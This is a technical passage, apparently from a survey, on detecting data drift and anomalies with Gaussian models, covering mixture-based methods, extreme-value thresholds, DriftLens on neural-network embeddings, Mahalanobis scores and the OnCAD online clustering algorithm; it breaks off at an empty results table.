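This distance between the two mixtures is zero only if they are identical, and a program can compute it exactly because the integral of a product of two Gaussians has a simple formula. It worked poorly, with AUCs from 0.51 on Optdigits to 0.97 on KDD-http. An approximate Kullback-Leibler divergence had AUCs from 0.29 to 0.98. Refitting adds noise. On Optdigits, even a single component requires estimating 2,144 means, variances and covariances from 500 points.

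### Re-weighting

The anomalies in these windows produce novel-region drift. For re-weighting drift, Asadi assigned each normal test point to its nearest component and built windows of only normal points that over-sampled the largest components. Asadi used the fixed radius of three here, so the AUC of 0.50 on Satellite and Optdigits only repeats the failure described above. The informative results come from the three datasets with the fewest features, where the unexplained mass had an AUC of 0.47 on KDD-http, 0.17 on KDD-smtp and 0.01 on Mammography. Maximum mean discrepancy had an AUC of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

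The reason is visible in the expected value of the statistic. If component $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the window, and a normal point from it lies outside every radius with probability $p_k$, then

$$E[U]=\sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

If all the $p_k$ are equal, as they are under the ideal model with the calibrated radius, the shares $w_k$ have no effect and the AUC is 0.5. In practice the $p_k$ differ. Large components probably fit their points better than small ones, so a window with more points from large components has fewer points outside. On Mammography, the share of points outside fell from about 4% in clean windows (20 points in 500) to 1.8% in drifted ones (nine points). The drifted windows were therefore easy to tell from clean ones, but an alarm that responds only to high values would miss them.

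Contrary to Asadi's conclusion, a statistic built on component membership can detect re-weighting if it counts how many points are nearest to each component. The largest component of the KDD-http mixture has a weight of 28.8%, so a window of 500 should contain about 144 of its points, with a standard deviation of ten. If its share rose to 40%, the expected count would be 200, more than five standard deviations higher. The unexplained mass cannot detect re-weighting because it discards these counts, but a monitor could track both without any extra fitting.

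Average log-likelihood did even worse, with an AUC of 0.04 or less on five datasets. SPLL did surprisingly well, given that it ignores the proportions of its clusters. It scored at least 0.79 on six datasets and failed only on Shuttle, with 0.30. As with log-likelihood, the calculation from the windows to the old clusters moved in the wrong direction, but the swapped calculation made up for this. When the large components dominate a window, k-means has few points from the small ones and may place no centre near them. The swapped calculation then detects them as it would detect clusters that had vanished.

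### Thresholds from extreme-value theory

Asadi flagged single points by using the negative log-likelihood as a score and setting thresholds with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large values. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, trace the theory's development to the North Sea flood of 1953. After the flood, Dutch statisticians needed to work out how high a dike must be to make flooding extremely unlikely. They had to extrapolate because records of ordinary waves included none that high.

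The usual technique, peaks over threshold, works as follows:

1. Choose a preliminary limit $t$ that only a small share of normal scores exceed, such as their 98th percentile.
2. Subtract $t$ from each score above it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\gamma$, which describes how heavy the tail is.
4. Calculate the threshold $z_q$ that a normal score should exceed with probability $q$.

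With $n$ scores, of which $N_t$ exceed $t$, the last step uses

$$z_q\simeq t+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma}-1\right].$$

The method does not require knowing the distribution of the scores, because for most distributions the excesses over a high limit approach the generalised Pareto form. However, the threshold depends heavily on the shape parameter $\gamma$. If 200 of 10,000 scores exceed $t$ and the target is one false alarm in 1,000 points, the threshold is $t+3.0\sigma$ when $\gamma$ is close to 0 and $t+4.9\sigma$ when $\gamma=0.3$.

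The fit extrapolates little when the target rate is higher. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) models the top 2% of calibration scores, requires at least 30 excesses and aims for a rate of 1%. Getting 30 excesses from the top 2% takes 1,500 scores. About half of the excesses lie above the final threshold, so the plain 99th percentile would give a similar threshold.

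The table shows how often held-out normal points exceeded Asadi's thresholds, and what share of the anomalies the 1% threshold caught.

| Data | Features | False-alarm rate per point, target 1% | False-alarm rate per point, target 0.1% | Anomalies caught at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% | 68% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% | 34% |
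| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% | 99% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% | 19% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% | 61% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% | 15% |

Asadi attributes the excess on Satellite and Optdigits to the difficulty of estimating densities with many features. The thresholds must add to it, because Asadi set them using the scores of the training points, which are biased downward, as in Hotelling's chart. For Gaussian data with 64 features and 3,040 training points, a 1% threshold set this way flags about 1.7% of new points if there is one component, and about 6% if four equal, well-separated components share the training points. The measured 4.13% lies within this range. A threshold set on held-out normal points would give roughly the right false-alarm rate however poor the mixture was, but it would catch even fewer than 15% of the anomalies.

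An error of this size matters more for windows than for points. If 1% of normal points lie outside, an alarm set at 12 or more outside points in a window of 500 would go off in about one clean window in 180. If the true share is 4.13%, it would go off in about 98% of clean windows. Asadi does not test an alarm level for the unexplained mass. A user could set one from the shares observed in held-out clean windows.

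Siffer and colleagues also assume that scores are independent and follow a fixed distribution. Their streaming algorithm, SPOT, keeps updating its alarm threshold using high scores that don't quite trigger an alarm. DSPOT, a variant for changing streams, first subtracts a local average from each value. This works for finding isolated anomalies, but it would hide a slow drift because the local average would move with it.

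Asadi's study tests Isolation Forest only at flagging single points, not at detecting drift. Its AUC was within about 0.01 of the mixture's on six datasets, but lower on Pendigits, at 0.79 against 0.97. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, was the best method on five of the seven datasets. However, it must store the whole training set, and it has no components to which an operator could trace an alarm.

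### How far the results carry over

The most serious limit on the comparison is that Asadi removed every labelled anomaly from the reference data before fitting. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that training sets often contain anomalies in practice. Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, measured the effect using ADBench, a large collection of anomaly-detection datasets. Gaussian mixtures had a mean AUC for single points of 0.879 with clean reference data, but 0.659 when the reference data included each dataset's usual anomalies. Isolation Forest was average with clean data but among the best methods with contaminated data.

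Contamination of the reference data can harm a mixture in two ways. *An adequacy approach for deciding the number of clusters* (2020) explains that if the number of components is fixed, outliers have to join one of them and distort its mean and covariance matrix. If the number is not fixed, they may get a component of their own. The second would easily happen on KDD-http, where the anomalies are largely duplicated attack records about ten standard deviations from the nearest component. At that distance, each record lowers the log-likelihood by roughly 50, while the total penalty for adding a component is only 52. A small batch of attack records in the reference data could therefore be enough to justify a new component, and all later attacks of the same kind would then count as explained.

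One remedy is to add a "noise component", a spread-out density that collects stray points so that they do not distort the Gaussian components. But *Some issues in robust clustering* (2023) points out that a group of outliers and a genuine cluster can be hard to tell apart. A rare but legitimate operating mode can produce much the same pattern in the data as a repeated fault. Other remedies act before or after the fit. *Self-contained Data Cleaning* removes suspicious training points according to how a neural network reconstructs them early in its training. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) uses evidence from a second source to correct the scores of a detector trained on contaminated data.

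Detectors differ widely in how much contamination they tolerate. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) took normal training data from a water-treatment testbed and added attack records equal to 1% to 10% of its size. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks found. In the worst case, F1 fell by 0.000 for Isolation Forest, 0.126 for Mahalanobis distance with a minimum covariance determinant fit, and 0.660 for the local outlier factor, which was the most accurate method in Asadi's test of single points. Ozbek and colleagues did not test Gaussian mixtures. They also split the data at random over time, so many injected records came from the same attacks as the test records, which would especially harm methods based on neighbours.

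The injected drift also favoured the unexplained mass, because labelled anomalies tend to lie far from normal data, whereas natural drift often moves a whole cluster a little. If every point in a component with 36 features shifts by one standard deviation in the same direction, the share beyond the calibrated radius rises from 1% to only 1.4%, or from five points to seven in a window of 500. Hotelling's test on single points has the same weakness.

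Some of the AUCs are also computed from few distinct anomalies. A window with 10% contamination needs 50, but KDD-smtp has only 30, so its contaminated windows must either repeat anomalies or contain fewer than intended. Satellite has 75, and two windows that each draw 50 of them share about 33 on average. Because of this overlap, the 40 contaminated windows are far from independent tests.

The mixture also had more data than most of the other detectors. It used between about 3,000 and 57,000 normal points, while maximum mean discrepancy, SPLL and four others used 500. More data would probably have helped those six, but not enough to close the gap at 2%. Even with an unlimited reference sample, the noise in the window itself would remain, and a rough calculation suggests that an AUC of 0.60 for maximum mean discrepancy would rise to no more than about 0.7. QuantTree and EI-kMeans had the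 full training set, and their AUCs still stayed below 0.6. SPLL might have gained most, because a larger sample would have given it a usable covariance matrix on Optdigits.

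## Gaussian models of neural-network features

The detectors described so far worked on tables with at most about a hundred features. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a Gaussian fitted to such photographs would need about 11 billion variances and covariances. Text has no fixed columns. Monitors of image, text and speech classifiers therefore often model the values that the classifier computes from its input. A neural network transforms its input layer by layer, and the list of values in one of the last layers is called an embedding. In the standard version of the language model BERT, the embedding of a text has 768 numbers, whatever the length of the text.

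Embeddings also suit Gaussian models better than pixels do. The last layer of most classifiers can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so training tends to gather inputs of the same class into one cluster. However, an embedding mainly keeps information that was useful for the training task. If a network trained to tell glaciers from forests gives pictures of the sea the same embeddings as glaciers, the classifier will mislabel them and the monitor will not detect the change.

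### DriftLens

Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, present DriftLens, a detector for classifiers that produce embeddings. It works as follows:

1. Pass the training data through the classifier and record the embedding and predicted label of each item.
2. Shorten the embeddings with principal component analysis. In most of the experiments, DriftLens kept the first 150 components for all the data together and 75 for each label.
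3. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of all the shortened embeddings, then do the same for each predicted label separately.
4. Draw 10,000 random windows from data that the classifier did not train on, such as its test set, and compute their distances from the reference. Discard the largest 1% and use the largest remaining distance as the threshold. Each label gets its own threshold.
5. In use, compute the same means and covariance matrices for each new window, and raise an alarm if a distance exceeds its threshold.

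The distance is the Fréchet distance between two Gaussians, one for the reference ($b$) and one for the window ($w$):

$$\mathrm{FDD}(b,w)=\|\mu_b-\mu_w\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_b+\Sigma_w-2\sqrt{\Sigma_b\Sigma_w}\big).$$

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With several features, the distance also reflects changes in correlation. If the correlation between two features with variance 1 changes from 0.9 to −0.9, the distance rises from 0 to 2.26, even though the means and variances stay the same. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) applies the same formula to features computed from event logs.

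Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the Fréchet distance does not divide by the variance, so a shift of the mean by 1 adds 1 to the distance whether the data normally vary by 0.1 or by 10 in that direction. DriftLens also discards the low-variance components, which Kuncheva and Faithfull found most useful for SPLL. If new inputs differ from the training data only along those components, DriftLens cannot detect the difference.

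The threshold comes from resampled windows, so non-Gaussian embeddings do not in themselves cause false alarms. They can hide drift, however, as in the earlier examples of one Gaussian fitted to two clusters. If one broad cluster with the same overall mean and variance replaced the two, the distance for the whole window would stay at 0. The separate Gaussians for each label would reveal the change if the classifier gave the two clusters different labels.

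### Why small windows look different

A window's mean and covariance matrix are estimates, so the distance is above zero even without drift. Suppose the reference has $d$ independent features with variance 1. In a window of $m$ points, each coordinate of the mean has an error with variance $1/m$, so

$$E\,\|\mu_b-\mu_w\|^2=\frac{d}{m}.$$

The covariance term is much larger, roughly $d(d+1)/(4m)$, because the window's covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, each estimated with its own error. The table lists the expected values for 150 components and no drift.

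| Points in the window | Mean term | Covariance term | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.60 | 25 | 25 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

With all 768 values of a BERT embedding, the distance for 1,000 points would be about 170. Greco and colleagues shorten the embeddings for a different reason. A covariance matrix computed from fewer points than features lacks full rank and can cause numerical errors in the matrix square root.

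A threshold is therefore valid for only one window size. In this example, the threshold for windows of 1,000 points would be slightly above 6, and every drift-free window of 500 would exceed it. DriftLens avoids this by resampling windows of the size it will use, but the number of points per label can still change. If a label falls from 200 points per window to 100, with no other change, its expected distance with 75 components rises from about 8 to about 17, so an alarm for a single label may only mean that the label has become rarer.

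Adding the two terms also makes small shifts of the mean harder to detect, because the covariance term varies more from window to window than the mean term does. With windows of 1,000 points and a 1% false-alarm rate per window, the mean in this example has to move by about 0.42 before DriftLens detects the shift half the time. If the mean term had its own threshold, a shift of 0.21 would be enough.

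### What DriftLens detected

The experiments covered 17 combinations of data and classifier. In most of them, Greco and colleagues left one class out of the training data and later mixed it into the windows. In others, they blurred the images or used recordings with unfamiliar accents. One classifier learned to recognise occupations from biographies in which all the nurses were women and everyone else was a man, and the genders were reversed in the drifted data.

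DriftLens was compared with four other detectors, including maximum mean discrepancy. Each was scored by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on clean windows and its accuracy on windows with 5% to 20% drift. DriftLens scored highest in 15 of the 17 cases. It averaged 0.82 on the larger datasets and 0.92 on the smaller ones, while the highest averages among the other detectors were 0.57 and 0.69.

DriftLens was also at least five times faster than the others. Excluding the time to compute the embeddings, it needed at most 0.2 seconds per window on a 2020 laptop, even with 500,000 reference points. The size of the reference sample hardly affects its speed because DriftLens stores only the component directions, means and covariance matrices.

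An earlier version of the study, *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024), gives detailed results for 13 cases. The table shows five of them, with windows of 1,000 items. Each cell gives the shares of windows flagged when new data made up 0%, 5% and 10% of the window, so the first figure is the false-alarm rate.

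| Data and classifier | New data | DriftLens | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | science and technology news | 0%, 98%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 73% |
| STL-10 photos, vision transformer | trucks | 3%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 7%, 100% |
| Intel landscapes, vision transformer | sea | 0%, 0%, 50% | 0%, 0%, 97% |
| 20 Newsgroups, BERT | posts about recreation | 16%, 78%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
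| Common Voice, Wav2Vec | other English accents | 7%, 19%, 38% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

DriftLens missed the sea pictures entirely when they made up 5% of the window. A new class with a 5% share moves the window's mean by only 5% of the distance between that class and the rest of the data. Asadi's method counts unusual points, an approach better suited to detecting such small shares if the new points lie far from the old ones.

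The comparison probably exaggerates DriftLens's advantage, because the detectors' thresholds were not equally well calibrated. Maximum mean discrepancy used a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of clean windows, but it flagged almost none in three of the five cases and all of them in the other two. The threshold was probably too strict in the first three because the reference sample and the windows held equal numbers from each class, which makes them more alike than random samples would be.

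In the other two cases, the likely problem is the reference data. A classifier fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so the embeddings of the two groups can differ even without drift. DriftLens allowed for this difference by setting its threshold on the test set, while the other detectors compared each window directly with training data. It would have been fairer to use resampled thresholds for all the detectors or to compare them by AUC.

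DriftLens also sometimes exceeded its false-alarm target of 1%. On the speech data, its false-alarm rate rose from 3% with windows of 500 to 7% with 1,000 and 16% with 2,000. On 20 Newsgroups with BERT, it rose from 8% with windows of 250 to 16% with 1,000. A small, constant difference between the test set and the later clean data would produce this pattern, because larger windows have less noise to hide it.

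Greco and colleagues also report that the distance follows the amount of drift closely, with a correlation of about 0.85 or more. This is weaker evidence than it seems. One test alternated clean windows with windows containing 40% drift, which are not hard to tell apart. The rank correlation was 0.849, the highest value possible for this pattern if no two distances are equal, which means that every drifted window scored higher than every clean one.

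All the windows in the experiments had nearly equal numbers of pictures from each known class. In practice the mix of classes changes, and this moves the mean of the window. A window full of familiar mountain pictures could therefore set off an alarm even if the classifier labels every picture correctly. The experiments do not measure how often this would happen, and whether such an alarm is useful depends on the application.

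### Scores for single inputs

Before DriftLens used Gaussians to model windows, Lee and colleagues (2018) used them in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* to decide whether a single input resembles the training data. They computed the mean embedding of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score of an input with embedding $f(x)$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean, as in SPLL but with known classes instead of k-means clusters.

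Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by pointing to the softmax layer, which turns an embedding into class probabilities. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the quadratic term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ is equal for all classes and cancels out of the probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $f$, as in a softmax layer. But a softmax layer does not imply Gaussian features, since many other distributions lead to the same layer. Better evidence is that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax layer.

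Lee and colleagues tested how well several scores could be used to reject pictures of house numbers given to a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the network's top probability and 86.6% for a method called ODIN. Slightly altering each image before scoring it and combining scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis result to 96.4%, so much of the method's success came from these additions.

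### Are embeddings Gaussian?

Greco and colleagues assume that embeddings are roughly Gaussian and cite their detection results in support. Müller and Hein (2025) checked the assumption directly in *Mahalanobis++*, using image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

One check of whether embeddings are Gaussian uses their length, or norm. In high dimensions, Gaussian points have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length averages 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. In SwinV2-B, a network with 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more than a fitted Gaussian model predicted, both between classes and within them. Plots of the features along several directions also showed many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The classes differed considerably in their variances, which contradicts the assumption that they share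 a covariance matrix.

By contrast, a vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe produced embeddings with roughly the lengths that the Gaussian model predicts, and the Mahalanobis score already worked well on them. How Gaussian the embeddings are therefore depends on how the network was built and trained, so users have to check each network.

Variable embedding lengths cause the Mahalanobis score to accept some unfamiliar images as normal. In SwinV2-B, short embeddings got low scores, which indicate normal data, whether or not the images belonged to a known class. A plain black image activates the network only weakly, so its embedding is short and it can pass as normal. Müller and Hein tried 17 kinds of simple synthetic image on three networks, and the score accepted at least 10% of the images for 5 kinds on one network, 10 on another and 14 on the third.

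Their remedy is to divide every embedding by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the scores:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|_2}.$$

None of the three networks then failed on any of the 17 kinds. The extreme values became less frequent. A measure of how much the class variances differ fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 for the augreg transformer.

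Müller and Hein tested 44 networks on five collections of unfamiliar images, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal ones. Normalising lowered the average share of unfamiliar images accepted as normal from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B, the share fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. The share rose by about two to three percentage points for three networks, two of which were augreg transformers whose embeddings needed no correction. Müller and Hein note that nobody had yet successfully applied full Gaussian mixtures to already trained networks at this scale.

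These error rates are high for single images, but drift is much easier to detect over a window of many images. Suppose a clean window of 1,000 independent images contains about 50 flagged ones, with a standard deviation of seven. If 10% of the images become unfamiliar, the expected count rises to 110 with normalised embeddings and to 103 without. Both are more than seven standard deviations above normal, so normalising would make little practical difference. It would also hide any drift that changes only the length of the embeddings. A change in the proportions of known classes can also go undetected, as with any average or count of such scores.

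### Monitoring a deepfake detector

Moving from single inputs to windows does not always work so well. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, monitored networks that distinguish genuine speech from synthetic speech. They fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of genuine training recordings and another to those of synthetic ones. A recording counts as close to a Gaussian if its Mahalanobis distance is below the 95th percentile of the training distances. The monitor accepts the detector's decision if the recording is close to exactly one Gaussian, and sends the recording for review if it is close to both or neither.

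Most of the variance in the 1,024-feature embeddings lay in a few directions, so the inverse covariance matrix was unstable. Prokeš and colleagues replaced the covariance matrix with a mixture:

$$\hat\Sigma=0.1\,\Sigma+0.9\,\lambda I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ the average variance of the features. This brings the distance close to an ordinary straight-line distance. A direction with ten times the average variance counts as if it had only 1.9 times the average, and one with no variance as if it had 0.9 times.

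The monitor greatly reduced the share of synthetic recordings that the system accepted as genuine without review. In one case this share fell from 59.4% to 0.15%, but the monitor sent 99.7% of all recordings for review.

Alerts were also common on new recordings from the benchmark that supplied the training data. The alert rates were 18% and 21% for two detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, and 78% and 81% for two trained on ASVspoof 5. By construction, at most 5% of the training recordings can be far from both references. Alerts also include recordings close to both, so the alert rates are not directly comparable with this 5% limit, but a gap this large suggests that the training distances did not represent new data well.

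Prokeš and colleagues point out that the test recordings came from other speakers and speech generators. The networks also fit their training data closely, which may have contributed. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) monitors a model of a manufacturing process. It avoids this problem by estimating the reference mean and covariance matrix from data outside the training set.

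A high alert rate on familiar data would be tolerable if the rate rose clearly after drift. On In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection of recordings, it rose to 76% and 58% for the two detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. But for one of them, MHFA, the alert rate was 21.0% on ASVspoof 2019 and 20.3% on ASVspoof 5, while the error rate rose from 1.4% to 17.5%, so counting alerts in each window would have missed this drift.

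## OnCAD and online elliptical clustering

Most of the detectors described so far fit their model once and do not update it. If normal conditions change with the seasons, such a detector raises false alarms until someone refits the model. Another family of detectors updates its ellipses with every observation. This saves memory and avoids retraining, but the model can also adapt to a fault as if it were normal data.

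This approach grew out of work on wireless sensor networks, in which battery-powered devices measure conditions such as temperature and humidity and report them by radio. Sending every reading drains the battery, so a device can save energy by modelling its normal readings and forwarding only the anomalies. Most earlier methods needed a fixed training period and assumed that conditions would not change. *Incremental elliptical boundary estimation for anomaly detection in wireless sensor networks* (Moshtaghi, Leckie and colleagues, 2011) proposed an elliptical boundary that the device updates as readings arrive. *Streaming analysis in wireless sensor networks* (Moshtaghi, Bezdek and colleagues, 2014) described a version that gradually gives old readings less weight, so it can follow seasonal change and slow sensor drift.

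In *Online clustering of multivariate time-series*, Moshtaghi, Leckie and Bezdek (2016) moved from one ellipse to several. Their algorithm keeps a list of elliptical clusters and one extra ellipse, the state tracker, which describes only the most recent data. When the tracker no longer overlaps any cluster in the list, the algorithm creates a new cluster.

*Online Cluster Validity Indices for Streaming Data* (Moshtaghi, Bezdek and colleagues, 2018) lists the recommended settings. Each new observation multiplies the weights of earlier ones in the tracker by 0.9, so the tracker describes roughly the last ten observations. Each cluster has an inner boundary at the 99% chi-square point and an outer one at 99.9%, which keeps large outliers from distorting the ellipse. The algorithm does not test points against these boundaries until the current cluster has 20 points, because an ellipse fitted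 to fewer is unreliable.

On a stream of 2,727 points whose mean jumped ten times, the algorithm found all 11 clusters. The jumps were easy to detect, since the first spanned a Mahalanobis distance of about nine. On two weeks of readings from a Swiss weather station, it found three clusters, which matched ordinary days, the high wind before a snowfall, and the snow itself. In a third stream, which had a small patch of noise in the middle of a ring of clusters, one ellipse grew until it covered both the noise and genuine data.

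### How OnCAD works

The 2016 algorithm assumes that only one cluster produces data at any time. Chenaghlou, Moshtaghi and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *Online Clustering for Evolving Data Streams with Online Anomaly Detection*, which introduced OnCAD (Online Clustering and Anomaly Detection). As Chenaghlou (2019) describes it in a doctoral thesis, *Data Stream Clustering and Anomaly Detection*, the algorithm works like this:

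1. Fit a mean and covariance matrix to the first $n'$ observations, assuming that they come from one cluster and include no anomalies.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new observation from every cluster. The observation belongs to every cluster whose 99% chi-square boundary contains it.
3. Use the observation to update the mean and inverse covariance matrix of those clusters, with weights that depend on the distances.
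4. If the observation lies outside every cluster, hold it unlabelled in a sliding window.
5. When an unlabelled observation becomes the oldest in the window, gather all the unlabelled ones. If there are at least $n'$, run DBSCAN on them and turn each group it finds into a new cluster. If the oldest observation is not in any group, label it an anomaly.

DBSCAN clusters points by finding dense regions. A point is a core point if enough other points lie within a radius $\varepsilon$, and core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other join the same cluster. Points that are not within $\varepsilon$ of any core point count as noise. OnCAD requires $n'$ points within the radius and derives $\varepsilon$ from the spread of the first cluster, so it works best if all clusters have a similar density.

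Updating the inverse covariance matrix directly is cheaper than inverting a new matrix every time. If a new point $x$ has weight $\eta$ and $r=x-m$ is its deviation from the old mean $m$, a standard form of the update is

$$m'=m+\eta\,r,\qquad (S')^{-1}=\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left[S^{-1}-\frac{\eta\,S^{-1}rr^\top S^{-1}}{1+\eta\,r^\top S^{-1}r}\right].$$

When all $n$ points in a cluster have equal weight, $\eta$ is $1/(n+1)$, so the cluster moves less as it gains points. With fading memory, $\eta$ stays constant. OnCAD takes no forgetting factor as input, so it appears to weight all the points in a cluster equally.

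### How long OnCAD waits

A single point outside every cluster could be an anomaly or the first point of a new cluster, and only later data can settle which. A window that is too short never collects enough points to form a cluster, while a long one delays the decision. Chenaghlou looks for the smallest sample that locates a cluster's mean well enough. The 95% confidence region for the mean must fit inside the ellipse that holds half of a Gaussian cluster:

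$$\frac{d}{n'-d}\,F_{0.95;\,d,\,n'-d}\;\le\;\chi^2_d(0.5).$$

The window length is then $\lfloor 1/\varphi_{\min}\rfloor\, n'$, where $\varphi_{\min}$ is the smallest share of the incoming data at which a new cluster can still be found. Chenaghlou set $\varphi_{\min}$ to 0.1 in the experiments.

The thesis gives $n'$ as 11 for two features and 69 for 20 features, but the printed inequality yields 9 and 25. The larger numbers work better because the inequality accounts only for error in the mean, while the ellipse also depends on the covariance matrix. The F distribution for an ordinary Gaussian fit implies that an ellipse fitted to 25 points with 20 features would exclude about 95% of later points from the same source. An ellipse fitted to 69 points with 20 features would exclude about 20%, and one fitted to 11 points with two features would exclude about 6%.

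With $\varphi_{\min}=0.1$, the window holds 110 observations for two features and 690 for 20. OnCAD labels a point inside a cluster at once, but a point outside may stay unlabelled for hundreds of further observations. DBSCAN also doesn't run until about a tenth of the window is unlabelled. If a fault affects 5% of the readings, OnCAD will usually report a series of separate anomalies rather than a new cluster.

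### Which event signals drift

OnCAD has no drift alarm as such. The event that comes closest is the creation of a new cluster, which indicates novel-region drift.

In Chenaghlou's test on the locations of terrorist attacks in Europe between 1970 and 2016, an isolated attack is an anomaly, whereas a series of attacks in a new area forms a new cluster. Clusters in Ireland and northern Spain appeared early, and those in Ukraine and Denmark towards the end. The cluster in northern Spain received almost no new attacks late in the stream, but this triggered no event and was visible only in the record of which cluster each attack had joined. Re-weighting drift also shows up only in a record of cluster assignments.

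Counting new clusters can also overestimate the number of changes. In the printed pseudocode, points that have just formed a cluster stay unlabelled, so the next of them to reach the end of the window would trigger DBSCAN again on much the same points. A program that raises an alarm for each new cluster has to relabel those points first.

### When points inside an ellipse come from elsewhere

OnCAD accepts any point inside a cluster's boundary as a member of that cluster. Its predecessor, which Chenaghlou and three colleagues published in 2017, used a more careful procedure. It reads the stream in fixed windows and keeps Gaussian clusters from earlier windows. For each window, it first determines which old clusters are active, meaning that they are producing data again, and runs a clustering algorithm only if many points remain unexplained.

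An inactive cluster's ellipse can still contain many points, so a count alone cannot show that a cluster is active. Chenaghlou gives an example with a window of 2,000 points and an old cluster whose ellipse covers 4% of the data range. If the points were scattered evenly over the range, about 80 would fall inside the ellipse. It contains 120, so a method that only counted points would treat the old cluster as active. But the ellipse overlaps a neighbouring cluster that produces most of the data, and the points inside it are not spread over its area as the old cluster's own points would be. If the old cluster were treated as active, real anomalies in the empty part of its ellipse would look normal.

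The 2017 method therefore also tests whether the points fill the whole volume of the ellipse:

1. Rescale the cluster so that it becomes a standard Gaussian, which turns the ellipse into a circle or sphere.
2. Describe each point by its distance from the centre and its angles.
3. Divide the range of each angle into equal intervals. Divide the distance so that each interval should hold the same share of a Gaussian cluster.
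4. Count the points per interval and compute the entropy of the counts, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The cluster is active if the entropy exceeds a threshold, 0.75 in the experiments, for the distance and for every angle.

For the cluster that really was active in the example, the entropy was 0.99 for the angle and 0.92 for the distance.

The test assumes that the angles of Gaussian points are evenly distributed. This is true with two features, but with more, all angles except one concentrate around 90 degrees. With four features and ten intervals, the least even angle of a perfectly fitting cluster would still have an entropy of about 0.87. With ten features, this falls to about 0.66, so the cluster would fail the test. Intervals with equal expected shares of the points, like those used for the distance, would solve the problem. It did not show up in Chenaghlou's experiments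 because they used at most four features.

OnCAD has no test of this kind. If a tight new cluster appears inside an old, broad ellipse, all its points count as members of the old cluster and no new cluster forms.

### How well the two methods performed

Chenaghlou compared the 2017 method with an ensemble that clusters every window and, on smaller streams, with an incremental version of the local outlier factor. The AUC here measures how well each method ranked individual points. On 4,417 temperature and humidity readings with artificial anomalies, the 2017 method had an AUC of 0.94 with windows of 200 points, compared with 0.89 for the ensemble and 0.64 for the local outlier factor. With windows of 1,000 points, its AUC fell to 0.80, while the ensemble's stayed at 0.89. On 18,312 weather readings from a site in the Pacific, the 2017 method had an AUC of 0.99 with every window length, while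 the ensemble's ranged from 0.95 to 0.97.

The 2017 method's main advantage is speed. On a large artificial stream with two features and windows of 200, it took 3.4 seconds and the ensemble took 783. With four features and windows of 1,000, it took 20 seconds and the ensemble took 101. The ensemble compares each window with a growing history, while the 2017 method rarely needs to run its clustering algorithm once it has seen every cluster.

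Chenaghlou tested OnCAD on artificial streams of at least 500,000 points with 2 to 20 features and 100 to 110 clusters. The tests compared it with online k-means, which received the true number of clusters, and ART-2, a neural network that groups similar inputs. Clustering quality was measured by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 if the clusters match the true groups perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. OnCAD scored best overall but was the slowest of the three.

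OnCAD reached an NMI of 0.92 on real readings from 12 gas sensors exposed to changing mixtures of ethylene and carbon monoxide, compared with 0.79 for ART-2 and 0.47 for online k-means. But Chenaghlou kept only readings from about four seconds after each change of gas, when the sensors had settled. This removed the gradual transitions, which would have been the hardest part for an algorithm that updates itself.

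A further test on one artificial stream, in which 5% of the points were anomalies, compared OnCAD with dedicated anomaly detectors.

| Method | Anomalies detected | False-alarm rate per point |
|---|---|---|
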